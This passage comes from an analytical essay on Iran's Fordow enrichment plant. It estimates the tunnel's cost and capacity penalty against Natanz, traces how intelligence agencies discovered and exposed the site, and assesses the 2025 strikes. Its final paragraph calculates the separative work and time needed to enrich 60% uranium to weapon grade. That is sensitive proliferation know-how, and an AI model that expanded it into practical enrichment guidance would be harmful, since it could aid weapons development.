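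The remaining $55 million was for the underground structure. Forden assumed pits 25 metres deep, with concrete floors, ceilings and walls two metres thick. Excavation at $3 a cubic yard came to $7 million, and concrete at $70 a cubic yard came to $37 million. Those sums imply about 400,000 cubic metres of concrete and 1.8 million cubic metres of excavation, which at a depth of 25 metres would cover roughly 71,000 square metres.

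Excavation and concrete together cost $44 million. Forden says that a 50% surcharge for working in a desert brings this to $55 million, but that is a 25% surcharge, and 50% would bring it to $66 million. The error makes little difference here. NTI reports that the halls were designed for 50,000 centrifuges, so the structure cost $1,100 per centrifuge place by Forden's total and $1,320 with the full surcharge.

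His unit prices are a bigger problem because they are low. Seventy dollars a cubic yard might cover wet concrete, but hardly the steel, formwork and labour needed to make a roof that can carry several metres of earth. Assuming $300 a cubic yard for finished concrete and $10 for digging, the structure would cost about $180 million, or $3,600 per place. Neither estimate includes ventilation or wiring. The $1,100 figure is therefore best treated as a low estimate for Natanz, and using it makes Fordow look worse by comparison.

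### Pricing the tunnel

Fordow's builders tunnelled into the side of a mountain, so Iran did not have to pay for the rock above the facility. In a covered pit like Natanz, each extra metre of depth means digging out and refilling another metre across the whole site. At Fordow, Iran had to pay to remove rock, support and line the tunnels, and dig access tunnels long enough to reach well under the mountain. The cost therefore depends on the volume of the tunnels and the price per cubic metre.

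The main hall in the seized drawings measures 250 metres by 13, giving it 3,250 square metres of floor. The drawings appear to be instructions for digging, since the Farsi captions on two of them translate as "Plan Measurement for Drilling" and "Measurement of the Excavation", according to Albright and colleagues. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid a schematic from the files over satellite images and found that it matched the tunnel entrances, with the long axis of the hall parallel to the mountain's ridge. Iran probably dug something close to the plan, although satellite images can confirm only the entrances.

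Centrifuges would have filled little of this space. One early layout fits cascades into an area 10 metres wide and 228 metres long. Each cascade measures 2 metres by 21 metres and holds about 168 centrifuges, so the 16 cascades in the main hall would cover less than 700 square metres, under a third of the area. Placed end to end, they would stretch 336 metres, which is longer than the area, so they must have stood at least two abreast. Most of the floor was for aisles, piping and the equipment that feeds and collects the gas.

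The hall also needs access routes and rooms for power and ventilation. The best guide to how much space these take is the same weapons programme's tunnel at Parchin, a military complex about 35 kilometres from Tehran. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2019) studied the tunnel's plans in the seized files and concluded that Iran most likely meant to make uranium metal parts for warheads there. In the final design, rooms took up only 1,645 of the 4,817 square metres of floor, and access routes took up the other two thirds.

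Fordow may have used its floor space more efficiently than that, because a single long hall needs fewer corridors than Parchin's eight workshops and three laboratories. But Fordow's plans included side tunnels and traps for bomb blast, which take up space without holding many machines. The low estimate below assumes a total floor area 1.5 times that of the main hall. The middle estimate uses Parchin's ratio of total floor to rooms. The high estimate treats the hall as equivalent to only Parchin's workshops, laboratories and installation rooms, which covered 1,156 square metres, and scales up everything else in proportion.

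The height of the tunnels also has to be assumed. An IR-1 is about two metres tall, but a hall 13 metres wide would normally have an arched roof, and pipes and cables run above the machines. The estimates use average heights of 6, 8 and 10 metres.

The weakest input is the price of tunnelling. At Parchin the builders cut the rock with a roadheader, a machine with a rotating cutting head on a boom, then reinforced the walls with mesh and lined them with concrete. Iran signed a contract for a complete facility with equipment installed, but Albright and colleagues obtained only its cover pages, without the attachments. Without an Iranian price, the table uses three assumed prices, $150, $400 and $1,000 per cubic metre, each covering digging, reinforcement and lining. Forden's $55 million works out at about $31 per cubic metre of pit at Natanz. A tunnel should cost many times more per cubic metre,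 because crews have to cut solid rock in a confined space, carry it out through a few openings and support the roof as they go.

| Rough estimate for Fordow's tunnels | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total floor area (square metres) | 4,900 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Assumed average height (metres) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Volume (cubic metres) | 29,000 | 76,000 | 135,000 |
| Assumed price per cubic metre | $150 | $400 | $1,000 |
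| Cost of the shell | $4.4 million | $30 million | $135 million |
| Shell cost per centrifuge place | $1,500 | $10,000 | $45,000 |

The last row divides by the 2,976 places that Iran declared. The high estimate is thirty times the low one because the low column combines all the cheap assumptions and the high column all the expensive ones, and neither combination is likely to be right. The price per cubic metre accounts for more of the spread than the area and height combined, so knowing the price of a single Iranian tunnelling contract would improve the estimate more than a better floor plan would.

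Part of the extra cost comes from the space Iran had to dig to reach and supply the centrifuges. Fordow's main hall has 1.1 square metres of floor per centrifuge place, compared with the 1.4 square metres implied by Forden's figures for Natanz, so Iran packed the machines at least as tightly. The access routes and service rooms add roughly twice the main hall's area, which brings the middle estimate for Fordow to 3.2 square metres per place.

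Iran's government may have paid a very different amount from any of these figures. The contractor at Parchin was apparently Khatam al-Anbiya, the construction arm of the Revolutionary Guard, and Iran Watch lists it among the firms involved in building Fordow. A Guard company digging on a Guard base could charge far more or far less than the work was worth. Market prices are still the better measure of what Iran gave up, because the crews and machines could have been used on other projects.

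### How much an expensive shell matters

With a cost per place for each shell, the capacity penalty follows from a short derivation. Let m be the price of a centrifuge, s the cost of an ordinary shell per place and b the cost of a buried shell per place. If every centrifuge delivers k SWU a year, the ordinary plant provides k / (m + s) SWU per dollar and the buried plant provides k / (m + b). The same capacity therefore costs more at the buried plant by the ratio

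cost ratio = (m + b) / (m + s)

and the penalty is

penalty = 1 − (m + s) / (m + b) = (b − s) / (m + b)

The output of each centrifuge, k, cancels out, so the long argument over whether an IR-1 delivers 0.44 SWU or more does not affect the penalty.

Forden's $20,000 for the centrifuge and $1,100 for the shell give a total of $21,100 per place at Natanz. If Fordow's shell cost ten times as much, or $11,000, which is close to the middle estimate, the total rises to $31,000. The cost ratio is then 1.47 and the penalty is 32%. The total rises by only about half because the shell would have been about 5% of the total at a full Natanz.

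The result depends heavily on the price of the centrifuge. The next table shows the penalty for three prices of Fordow's shell, with Natanz kept at $1,100 per place. The $100,000 machine represents a more advanced model, and its price is illustrative.

| Price of one centrifuge | Penalty with a $1,500 shell | Penalty with an $11,000 shell | Penalty with a $45,000 shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 6% | 62% | 88% |
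| $10,000 | 3% | 47% | 80% |
| $20,000 | 2% | 32% | 68% |
| $40,000 | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| $100,000 | less than 1% | 9% | 30% |

Burying an IR-1 would have cut capacity per dollar by well over half if Iran could make the machine for $5,000, but by less than a fifth if it cost $40,000. Breakages push the figure towards the bottom of the table, because replacing failed centrifuges means paying for more than one machine per place. Switching to better models has the same effect, because Iran presumably spent more on each IR-6 it put into Fordow, while the tunnel cost no more than before.

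The price of the ordinary plant matters much less. The penalty in the main example is 32%, and it would rise only to 35%, the shell's share of Fordow's total, if Natanz's shell had been free. The fact that Natanz is itself partly protected therefore has little effect on the estimate. Raising Natanz's cost has a larger effect. If its structure cost $3,600 per place, as it would with more realistic prices for concrete and digging, the penalty would fall to about 24%.

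The penalty falls further if the comparison uses the machines Iran had installed rather than those it planned. Forden's $55 million would have been nearly $7,900 for each of the 7,000 centrifuges he counted in 2009, and the penalty against the half-built Natanz is only about 10%. By May 2025 Natanz had some 17,400 machines installed, which brings the penalty back to 25%. The comparison with a full Natanz is still the better guide for someone choosing between two plants before either is built.

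Iran would have gained more value for money by getting the IR-1 centrifuge to work properly than it lost by putting the plant inside a mountain, at least on the middle estimate of what the tunnel cost. At 0.44 SWU per machine, $1 million spent on a full Natanz would buy about 21 SWU a year, while at 0.8 SWU per machine it would buy about 26 SWU a year inside the mountain at Fordow.

### Costs outside the formula

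The calculation covers only rock, concrete and centrifuges, leaving out the feed equipment, power supply and other services that a plant of any size needs. Iran Watch's list of firms involved in building Fordow includes Iran Transfo, a transformer maker, and several electrical companies. Natanz already had these kinds of systems, but Fordow needed its own.

Suppose either site needed $20 million of equipment and support buildings regardless of the number of centrifuges. That would add $400 per place at a full Natanz and about $6,700 per place at Fordow, raising the penalty from 32% to 43%. The $20 million is invented, and some of the equipment would grow with the size of the plant. Still, a fairly modest fixed cost has a similar effect to a much more expensive tunnel.

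Using a military site may have saved money. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* describes the site as originally a tunnel facility associated with the Revolutionary Guard, and Al-Monitor (2013) calls it a former Guard base. If Iran is right that it took over a tunnel already prepared for general protection, most of the digging was paid for before anyone decided to enrich uranium there. The extra spending on the shell might then have been only the cost of fitting it out, though the tunnel would still have had an opportunity cost, since the Guard could have used it for something else. If instead Iran began digging an enrichment plant in 2002, as the seized drawings indicate, the whole tunnel counts toward the plant's cost and the savings are limited to things like land, roads and fences.

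Iran also paid for some of the work twice, because it rebuilt one hall after the plant was exposed. The extra excavation was probably minor compared with the original tunnelling, but a hall full of precise pipework would have been expensive to replace. If the inspectors' suspicions about the hall were right, this expense came more from secrecy than from building deep underground.

Air defence also adds to the cost. Alma Center's *The Fordow Enrichment Facility* reports that anti-aircraft batteries protect the site. Only the batteries that Iran would not otherwise have bought count towards the penalty, and a country that expected an attack would want to defend Natanz as well. But a battery at Fordow protects about 3,000 centrifuges, while one at Natanz could protect up to 50,000, so air defence costs more per centrifuge place at Fordow.

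Delay is harder to put into dollars, but Parchin gives some idea of how long the digging at Fordow took. Crews at Parchin began work at the end of April 2002 and finished excavating about 11 months later, in late March 2003. At the same pace, the 9,500 square metres in Fordow's middle estimate would have taken a little under two years, far less than the gap of more than seven years between the plant's planned completion and the start of enrichment. Parchin was also running late by the time excavation ended, because its builders had expected to finish the whole facility in 385 days and were still lining the tunnels near the end of that period.

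Suppose tunnelling delays a plant by two years and capital costs 10% a year. If the owner waits until the tunnel is ready before buying centrifuges, only the money spent on the shell sits idle. The shell's cost grows from $11,000 to about $13,300 per place, and the penalty rises from 32% to 37%. If the owner spends all the money at the start and enrichment is worth 10% less for each year it arrives late, the penalty reaches 44%. For a state that wants a bomb before its enemies can act, a two-year delay may reduce the value of the capacity much more than this calculation assumes.

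Iran's latest deep site shows how long such projects can take. According to RTVI's *Что скрывает гора Кирка в Иране*, a Russian-language article from July 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security believes that construction at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, began in 2020 and that the facility is at least 100 metres underground. Iran announced it as a replacement for a destroyed centrifuge workshop. Ynetnews' *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) reports that satellite images showed work there speeding up sharply in 2026, six years after it started. The site may have become useful before then. Israeli intelligence claims that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the tunnels in autumn 2025, but international inspectors have no way to check this. A half-finished tunnel can be used to store centrifuges years before it is ready to run them, because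 storage requires much less.

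## Establishing when Fordow was found and how

Western intelligence agencies began watching the mountain at Fordow in 2006, about four years after digging started. They needed roughly three more years to become confident that Iran was building a centrifuge plant inside it. Satellites could photograph the digging from the start, but the agencies reportedly also needed a human source and access to Iranian computers to learn what the tunnels were for. When the American, British and French leaders exposed the plant on 25 September 2009, Iran had hidden its purpose from the public for about seven years and, as far as anyone knows, had not enriched any uranium there.

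### The first digging

A progress table from the first half of 2002, in Iran's seized files, gives 23 September 2001 as the planned start of work on the plant. Albright and colleagues report that the plant should have been 10% finished when the table was made, but the table lists it at zero. Iran had therefore missed the start date, and digging probably began in 2002.

In 2009, nine years before Israel seized the files, the IAEA had already used commercial satellite images to date the digging to the same year, 2002. The two pieces of evidence are independent, so that date is fairly firm. Only the files indicate that Iran was already digging for an enrichment plant.

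Albright and colleagues published an image from June 2004 showing two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of spoil. An image from March 2005 looks almost the same. The IAEA says work resumed in 2006. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, found no renewed construction in an image from 10 June 2006, so work probably resumed in the second half of that year.

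Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist who disputes much of the official account, writes in Common Dreams (2012) that an armed Iranian opposition group, the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, had already drawn attention to the site at a press conference in December 2005.

### Seeing a site and knowing its purpose

The anti-aircraft battery that Iran installed to defend Fordow seems to have exposed the site. TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, which draws on an interview with Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, says the agency noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved a battery there. Western officials gave the Guardian a similar account, which appears in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. Analysts wanted to know what the missiles were protecting, and satellite images then showed extensive excavation.

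At that point Fordow was one of several suspect sites, and its tunnels were not unusual. Inter Press Service's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) quotes Paul Brannan, an imagery analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, as saying that Iran's military "has hundreds of these around Iran". Albright and colleagues report that the allies called Fordow an "enigma site" because they could not agree on its purpose. The IAEA reportedly also knew of the site for several years but could not work out what was happening inside.

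Analysts had several explanations for the site. Western agencies took it for military storage, according to The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023), which reprints a New York Times investigation. Iran was also suspected of having secret laboratories and factories. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts thought the site might be a decoy, meant to hold Western attention while Iran worked elsewhere.

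The decoy theory was reasonable because a missile battery is easy to move and to see from above, and Iran had plenty of tunnels to put one beside. A good decoy would look like a real site in satellite images, so the agencies needed evidence from inside the mountain or from people who knew the plans.

The Institute for Science and International Security's work shows how little satellite images could establish. Days after the site was exposed, the Institute judged in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* that the tunnels visible in 2004 and 2005 looked like another military facility, which Iran had probably chosen for centrifuges later. In November 2009, Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* put the start of the enrichment plant's construction between January 2006 and June 2007. Ten years later, Albright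 and colleagues used the seized files to argue that the same tunnel entrances had belonged to an enrichment plant from the beginning.

Knowing that an enrichment plant was in a tunnel near Qom was not enough to identify the tunnel immediately. On the day of the announcement, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) presented two candidates, both inside military compounds. The institute settled on one two days later.

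### How the agencies reportedly settled it

Albright and colleagues give the most detailed chronology, drawing on official briefings and a 2010 interview with a senior American official. In late 2007 one ally saw work in satellite images that made a nuclear purpose seem more likely. Another ally followed up, probably through human sources. By early 2009 the United States, Britain, France and Israel had high confidence that the site was a centrifuge plant, because they had learned that Iran was installing equipment such as cascade piping. Such piping would make little sense in a storage depot, and satellites could not have seen it through the rock.

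The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, issued on the day of the exposure, also dates high confidence to "earlier this year". TIME reports that little doubt remained by the spring, while the Guardian reports that American, British and French agencies reached their conclusion in the summer. An official acknowledged at the White House briefing that confidence grew gradually, which partly explains why the dates differ.

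The human source reportedly spied for Britain. According to The Irish Times, a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv in April 2008 and told the Israelis that Britain had a spy with access to Iran's nuclear secrets. The intelligence Britain shared included information about Fordow. Yoni Koren, then chief of staff to Israel's defence minister, later recalled that it "shocked us". The article identifies the spy as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister whom Iran executed in January 2023.

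Akbari could plausibly have known about the plant. He had served as deputy and adviser to Ali Shamkhani, who headed the Defence Ministry when officials drafted the agreement for the plant to enrich uranium to weapon grade. But most of the people who described Akbari's role spoke anonymously, Britain has never confirmed it, and his family denies that he was a spy. The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace, reports Akbari's claim that interrogators tortured him for 3,500 hours and forced him to make a false confession. Long before Iran publicly accused Akbari, Ynet's *British agent exposed true purpose of Qom reactor* had reported the claim about a British agent. The evidence that Britain had a source is therefore stronger than the evidence that the source was Akbari.

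The evidence for computer intrusion is weaker. Jacquard told TIME that the Americans could combine other agencies' intelligence with what they were learning by infiltrating Iranian computers, but he was an outside consultant. Panetta confirmed that the CIA had conducted covert operations in the area but declined to describe them.

An official at the White House briefing made the doubtful claim that the United States had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site as a covert centrifuge plant, and had only waited for construction to progress. If that were true, Western agencies probably would not have taken the site for military storage, and the British report in 2008 probably would not have come as a shock.

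The claim is also hard to reconcile with the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, in which American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that covert enrichment work in Iran had probably stopped in 2003 and probably not restarted by mid-2007. In an article for Inter Press Service (2009), Porter cites an intelligence source who said that even the full, unpublished estimate did not mention any evidence of a second enrichment site. The agencies had probably seen the tunnels by then without knowing what they were for.

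### The disclosure in September 2009

The Americans and their allies chose to wait before exposing Fordow, so the date of exposure is not a reliable guide to when they found it. An official at the White House briefing said that a facility like this "could have multiple uses" at an early stage, so disclosing it too soon would have been a mistake. A reporter objected that such plants are harder to get rid of once they are built.

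Diplomacy was another reason for delay. Iran had agreed to meet six major powers on 1 October, and a Western diplomat told the Guardian that revealing the plant earlier would have brought accusations of "torpedoing the process". TIME reports that the Europeans wanted to expose the plant at once, while the Americans were more cautious. The agencies spent the summer preparing a joint presentation, which American leaders wanted ready by the third week of September.

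Iran moved first, writing to the IAEA on Monday 21 September that it was building a "new pilot fuel enrichment plant" to enrich uranium to up to 5%. The letter gave so little detail that American officials said only that they had reason to believe it referred to Fordow. On Wednesday Barack Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant at a meeting in New York. American, British and French intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday, and the three countries' leaders made their announcement in Pittsburgh on Friday morning.

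This is the best documented part of the timeline, but the sources conflict on one date, that of the IAEA briefing, which was almost certainly Thursday 24 September. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* puts it on Wednesday. But in the White House's *Statements By President Obama French President Sarkozy And British Prime Minister Brown* (2009), Obama said on Friday that it took place "yesterday", and an official at that day's press briefing specified Thursday afternoon, Vienna time.

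### Why Iran disclosed the plant

At the press briefing, American officials said that Iran had learned its secret was out and might have written the letter to protect itself. They would not say how they knew. The written material from the same day was more cautious. The talking points said only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the timing of the letter. In the Q&A, the answer to why Iran had revealed the plant was "We do not know."

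Porter uses that answer to argue that the officials claimed more than they knew. He also cites the 2011 memoir of Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA when Iran disclosed the plant and was annoyed to hear about it only after Iran's letter had arrived. ElBaradei writes that Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser, told him the United States "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". Greg Thielmann, a Senate intelligence committee staffer in 2009, told Porter that the evidence that Iran thought the site had been discovered was "all circumstantial".

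Porter suggests that Iran wanted a stronger bargaining position in the October talks. He also argued in his 2009 article that Iran feared an American attack less than it had in 2007, and so had less reason to withhold information. He doubts that Iran ever counted on secrecy at Fordow, since it must have known that the Americans were watching the site.

He is right that the officials offered no public proof, but some of his other points are weaker. Einhorn had a reason to stress uncertainty because he was explaining a delay to an angry ElBaradei, and the American documents describe high confidence months earlier. Iran may have known that satellites were photographing Fordow and still expected analysts to mistake it for a depot, as they reportedly did.

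The timing of the letter fits both explanations, because the talks gave Iran reason both to show strength and to fear that the Americans would reveal the plant. Other evidence points towards fear. Thielmann said the letter looked hurriedly put together, and workers were still stripping out one of the halls when inspectors arrived five weeks later. Iran had also arrested Akbari in 2008 on suspicion of spying for Britain and held him for four months, according to his brother and two family friends. By the same account, Iran did not connect him to the Fordow leak until much later. Iran probably disclosed the plant because it expected someone else to do so, but this is an inference.

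### The start date and the duty to declare

Iran also argued that it had declared the plant early. In March 2007, it had stopped applying the newer version of a provision called Code 3.1, which required early notice, and said that it was returning to the older version. According to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, the older version required design information only six months before nuclear material arrived.

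Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, said that Iran had given 18 months' notice before feeding in any gas, when the rules required only six, and that this "should be appreciated, not condemned". The IAEA's legal adviser had already rejected the basis of this defence in March 2009, saying that such rules can change only if both parties agree.

Because Fordow took so long to build, the two versions of the rule set very different deadlines for declaring it. Fordow began enriching in December 2011, so under the older version Iran could have lawfully kept it secret until about June of that year. Under the newer version, Iran would have had to declare the plant before it started digging.

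Whether Iran broke the rule depends partly on when construction began. Iran said it had started building the enrichment plant in the second half of 2007, after it had gone back to the older rule. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (2009), wrote that nobody believed the claim. American officials argued that construction had begun before March 2007, and that Iran had therefore broken the rule even if it had been free to withdraw. Several governments told the IAEA that design work dated from 2006.

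Porter argues for a later start, citing the 2007 intelligence estimate and a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Salehi said his agency took over a military ammunition dump in 2008 and only then began work on the plant. But Iran's own letter gives an earlier date. The estimate is also weak support, because the intelligence agencies may not have known the plant existed.

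His account of why Iran changed the rule is more persuasive. Iran notified the IAEA of the change on 29 March 2007, two days after the United States had begun a large naval exercise in the Persian Gulf. A politician from Iran's governing coalition said the country should not volunteer information about nuclear sites that the Americans might misuse. Design information can help an attacker choose where to aim, which gave Iran a motive for secrecy but no legal right to it.

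Iran offered one piece of physical evidence that it had converted an existing tunnel not designed for enrichment. According to a diplomatic source in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials said they had to change the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit the space. However, the seized files contain several early layouts that try different ways of fitting cascades into the same tunnel. Planners designing an enrichment plant from scratch would have faced the same problem once they had set the tunnel's dimensions.

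If the files are genuine, they undermine Iran's chronology but also complicate the American legal argument. A decision to build in 2001 would have come before Iran accepted the newer rule in February 2003, and digging had probably begun before then too. Iran would still have had to report the site, because the rule also requires updates during design and construction, and work continued into 2004. So Iran probably broke the rule whichever start date is correct, provided the IAEA is right that Iran could not withdraw from it unilaterally.

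### How long the secrecy lasted

How long Fordow stayed secret depends on the starting point and on who did not know about it. Each period in the table ends with the public statement of 25 September 2009.

| Starting point | Date | Time until exposure | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First construction | 2002 | about 7 years | Commercial images and the seized schedule |
| CIA notices the missile battery | 2006 | about 3 years | CIA director's interview and anonymous officials |
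| Start of the enrichment plant, according to Iran | Second half of 2007 | about 2 years | Iran's letter, which other evidence contradicts |
| An ally sees suspicious work | Late 2007 | just under 2 years | One interview with an American official |
| Britain shares its intelligence | April 2008 | 17 months | Mostly anonymous officials |
| High confidence that it is a centrifuge plant | Early 2009 | 6 to 9 months | American documents and briefings |

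The best estimate is that Iran hid the Fordow plant from the public for seven years. The intelligence agencies that mattered most for a possible attack were watching it for the last three of those years, and some had probably learned its purpose by the spring of 2008.

Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium at Fordow while the plant was secret. Inspectors in October 2009 found mounting pads and pipes but no centrifuges, and Iran said it had never brought nuclear material into the plant. Enrichment began under inspection, 27 months after the plant was exposed. If Iran had kept to its original schedule and finished in March 2004, the plant could have run in secret for about five and a half years. But the main plant at Natanz did not start producing low-enriched uranium until 2007, so for about half of that time Fordow would have needed feed from abroad or had to start from natural uranium,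 which is slower.

Secrecy did give Iran time to build. By September 2009 the tunnel existed and construction of the plant was well advanced, so foreign governments had lost the chance to object while the site was still only an excavation.

### Sites that nobody found

Fordow's seven years can't be used to estimate how long a plant usually stays hidden. Only discovered sites have a known discovery date, and those found early are overrepresented among them. Suppose each hidden site has a 5% chance of discovery each year. Within ten years, about 40% of the sites will have been found, and those will have stayed hidden for about five years on average. An analyst who looked only at those sites would conclude that the average is five years, when the true average for all sites is 20.

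The number of undiscovered sites is also unknown, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from one success. The agencies that found Fordow might have found the only secret enrichment plant or one of five. In 2009 the IAEA told Iran that the declaration of Fordow reduced its confidence that no other nuclear facilities were under construction. Iran replied that it had none to declare. An American official at the White House briefing refused to say how many secret sites the United States thought Iran had.

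Finding Fordow also left open whether Iran had a secret conversion plant to supply it with uranium gas. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) thought Iran could have built one or bought the material illicitly.

Fordow was also unusually likely to be discovered. Iran dug it into a mountain on a military base and put missiles beside it. Western agencies were already searching for a second enrichment plant, because they had assumed since the exposure of Natanz in 2002 that Iran would build one. Britain apparently had a source near the top of Iran's Defence Ministry. A plant in an ordinary building, in a country that nobody suspected, would have been much harder to find. Inspectors may also know that a plant exists without knowing where it is, as the IAEA's difficulty in locating the declared plant at Isfahan shows.

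The seized files partly get around this problem because they list what Iran planned, whether or not anyone had found it. They describe a secret pilot enrichment plant, separate from Fordow, that the planners recorded as 4% finished in the first half of 2002. Albright and colleagues think it may have involved a relatively small number of centrifuges, but do not know its size or location. Iran may have abandoned it early, leaving little to find, or it may have built a small plant that outsiders never located.

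## Judging what the rock protected

Fordow lasted almost sixteen years after its exposure and enriched uranium for about nine and a half of them. American bombers probably wrecked it on 22 June 2025. It is hard to say how many of those years were due to the rock, because Natanz had been public knowledge for longer and also lasted until June 2025, with only about 8 metres of cover. Israel attacked Natanz nine days before the Americans bombed Fordow.

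### Enriching in the open

Fordow was already under inspection when it began enriching in December 2011, so from then on it relied on rock and air defences. Iran enriched there for about four years, until the 2015 agreement took effect. Besides banning enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years, the agreement capped it at 3.67% elsewhere, as the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025) recalls. But it left Fordow open, and Iran was enriching there again by November 2019. (The BBC dates the return to 2021, probably because Iran went back to making 20% uranium there in that year.)

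By June 2025 Fordow was Iran's main site for enriching to 60%, while the underground halls at Natanz mostly made uranium below 5%. Iran was therefore using its best-protected space for the later steps, which take much less work than the earlier ones. Dividing the work this way also reduces the capacity penalty. Of the 193 SWU needed for a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, about 59 come after the uranium has reached 3%. If a state does only that part under a mountain, where capacity costs 1.47 times as much, the whole job costs about 14% more, compared with 47% if it does everything there.

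The saving is useful only if the less protected plant survives long enough to build up a stock. Natanz did, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, potentially enough for nine bombs by the IAEA's count.

### Israel's attack on Natanz

On 13 June 2025 Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, along with the site's substation, main power supply building and back-up generators. The IAEA said that day that it had no indication of a physical attack on the underground halls, but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges in them. Three days later its head, Rafael Grossi, told the BBC that the centrifuges had very probably been "severely damaged, if not destroyed altogether". About 15,000 had been running, according to JNS's *IAEA* (2025).

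A power cut can damage centrifuges because their rotors are finely balanced and spin extremely fast. If one goes out of control, its parts smash into each other and can damage the rest of the cascade. For a few days, it therefore looked as if the attacker had wrecked the buried plant at Natanz without touching its halls.

That reading did not last. On 20 June, Grossi (2025) reported in *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that ground-penetrating munitions appeared to have hit the main hall on the first day. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso found two or three small craters above the halls in an image from 14 June, which they thought fitted a narrow penetrating weapon that directs its blast forward. Even Israeli officials doubted how well these weapons had worked, so it is unclear how much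 of the damage came from the power cut and how much from the penetrators.

The Americans then dropped two of their heaviest penetrating bombs on Natanz on 22 June. Albright and his colleagues later laid an image of the crater over one taken during construction and concluded that the bombs had probably gone straight through the eight metres of cover into the enrichment hall.

Fordow was probably exposed to a power cut too, since its transformers and water chillers stood in a separate building. Israel is not known to have attacked them. An Iranian news agency reported limited damage at Fordow after an Israeli strike on about 14 June, but Israel did not confirm the attack, and Grossi said on 20 June that the IAEA knew of no damage there. A power cut would have done less harm by then, because Iran had had more than a week's warning, and operators who expect a cut can remove the gas and slow the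 machines in a controlled way.

### Twelve bombs on Fordow

Israel could not destroy Fordow from the air by itself. *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites reports from before the attack that only the United States had a conventional weapon that could severely damage the plant. The weapon was the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb, and American aircraft dropped twelve of them on Fordow in the early hours of 22 June.

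The bombs left two groups of three holes, which implies an average of two bombs per hole. Albright and Faragasso matched the holes to the layout in the seized drawings. One group was at the ventilation shaft, which connects to a central passage that leads to the two main halls. The other was on the far side of the ridge, at a small service structure directly above the south end of the centrifuge hall. They think the planners meant the blast to break through there and travel along the hall between its side walls.

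By the usual estimate, the halls lie 20 to 30 metres below the bomb's reported reach. Hitting the same point more than once, where Iran had already cut into the rock, would have narrowed the gap. The bombs may not have needed to reach the halls to damage the centrifuges, because 80 metres of rock can transmit the shock even if it stops the bomb. Grossi expected heavy damage partly because centrifuges are sensitive to vibration.

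Iran knew that the shafts were a weak point. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, report that it had reinforced them with concrete pads before the attack. The service structure was visible to satellites only briefly, in late 2009, before Iran covered it with earth. But Fordow had just been exposed, so outsiders had every reason to photograph the mountain, and the loss of secrecy probably helped the attackers find the best places to hit the rock.

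Iran also blocked the tunnel entrances with soil shortly before the strike. Satellites had photographed a line of trucks outside one of them, but the trucks alone don't show whether Iran was moving things out or in. Many took them as a sign that Iran was removing uranium or equipment. Albright and Faragasso raise the opposite possibility, that Iran thought Fordow invulnerable and was bringing valuables in.

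### How sure anyone is about the damage

No outside inspector has entered Fordow since the strike, so every published assessment of the damage relies on inference or intelligence. President Trump called the attacks "a spectacular military success" on the night they took place, before anyone could have assessed the halls. Grossi told the IAEA's board on 23 June that he expected "very significant damage" but that nobody could yet have assessed it fully. By 26 June, according to Ynet's *IAEA chief*, he was confident that the centrifuges were no longer running, though satellite images could not show the full extent of the damage.

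WBHM's *Obliterated?* reports that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission called Fordow "inoperable". Israel had an interest in saying so, but the claim is modest, because a plant with no ventilation and blocked entrances is inoperable even if many of its centrifuges are intact. Albright and Faragasso judged Fordow "likely severely damaged or destroyed". Albright also told WBHM that it might be hard to find out what had happened unless someone went in.

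The main dissent came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Its leaked first assessment, described in the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*, suggested that the strikes had not destroyed the core components of Iran's nuclear programme and had delayed it by months, not years. The agency rated the assessment "low confidence" because it was so early.

The leak concerns the whole programme, so it contradicts the other verdicts less than it seems to. Iran could have lost every machine at Fordow and still be only months from enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. By the SWU formula, making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium from 60% uranium takes about 44 kilograms of feed and only 56 SWU, if the waste contains 20% uranium-235. A single cascade of 174 IR-6s, at 6.6 SWU a year each, could do that in about two and a half weeks once it was running properly. Iran had also made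 centrifuges that it never installed at Natanz or Fordow, and inspectors have not accounted for them.

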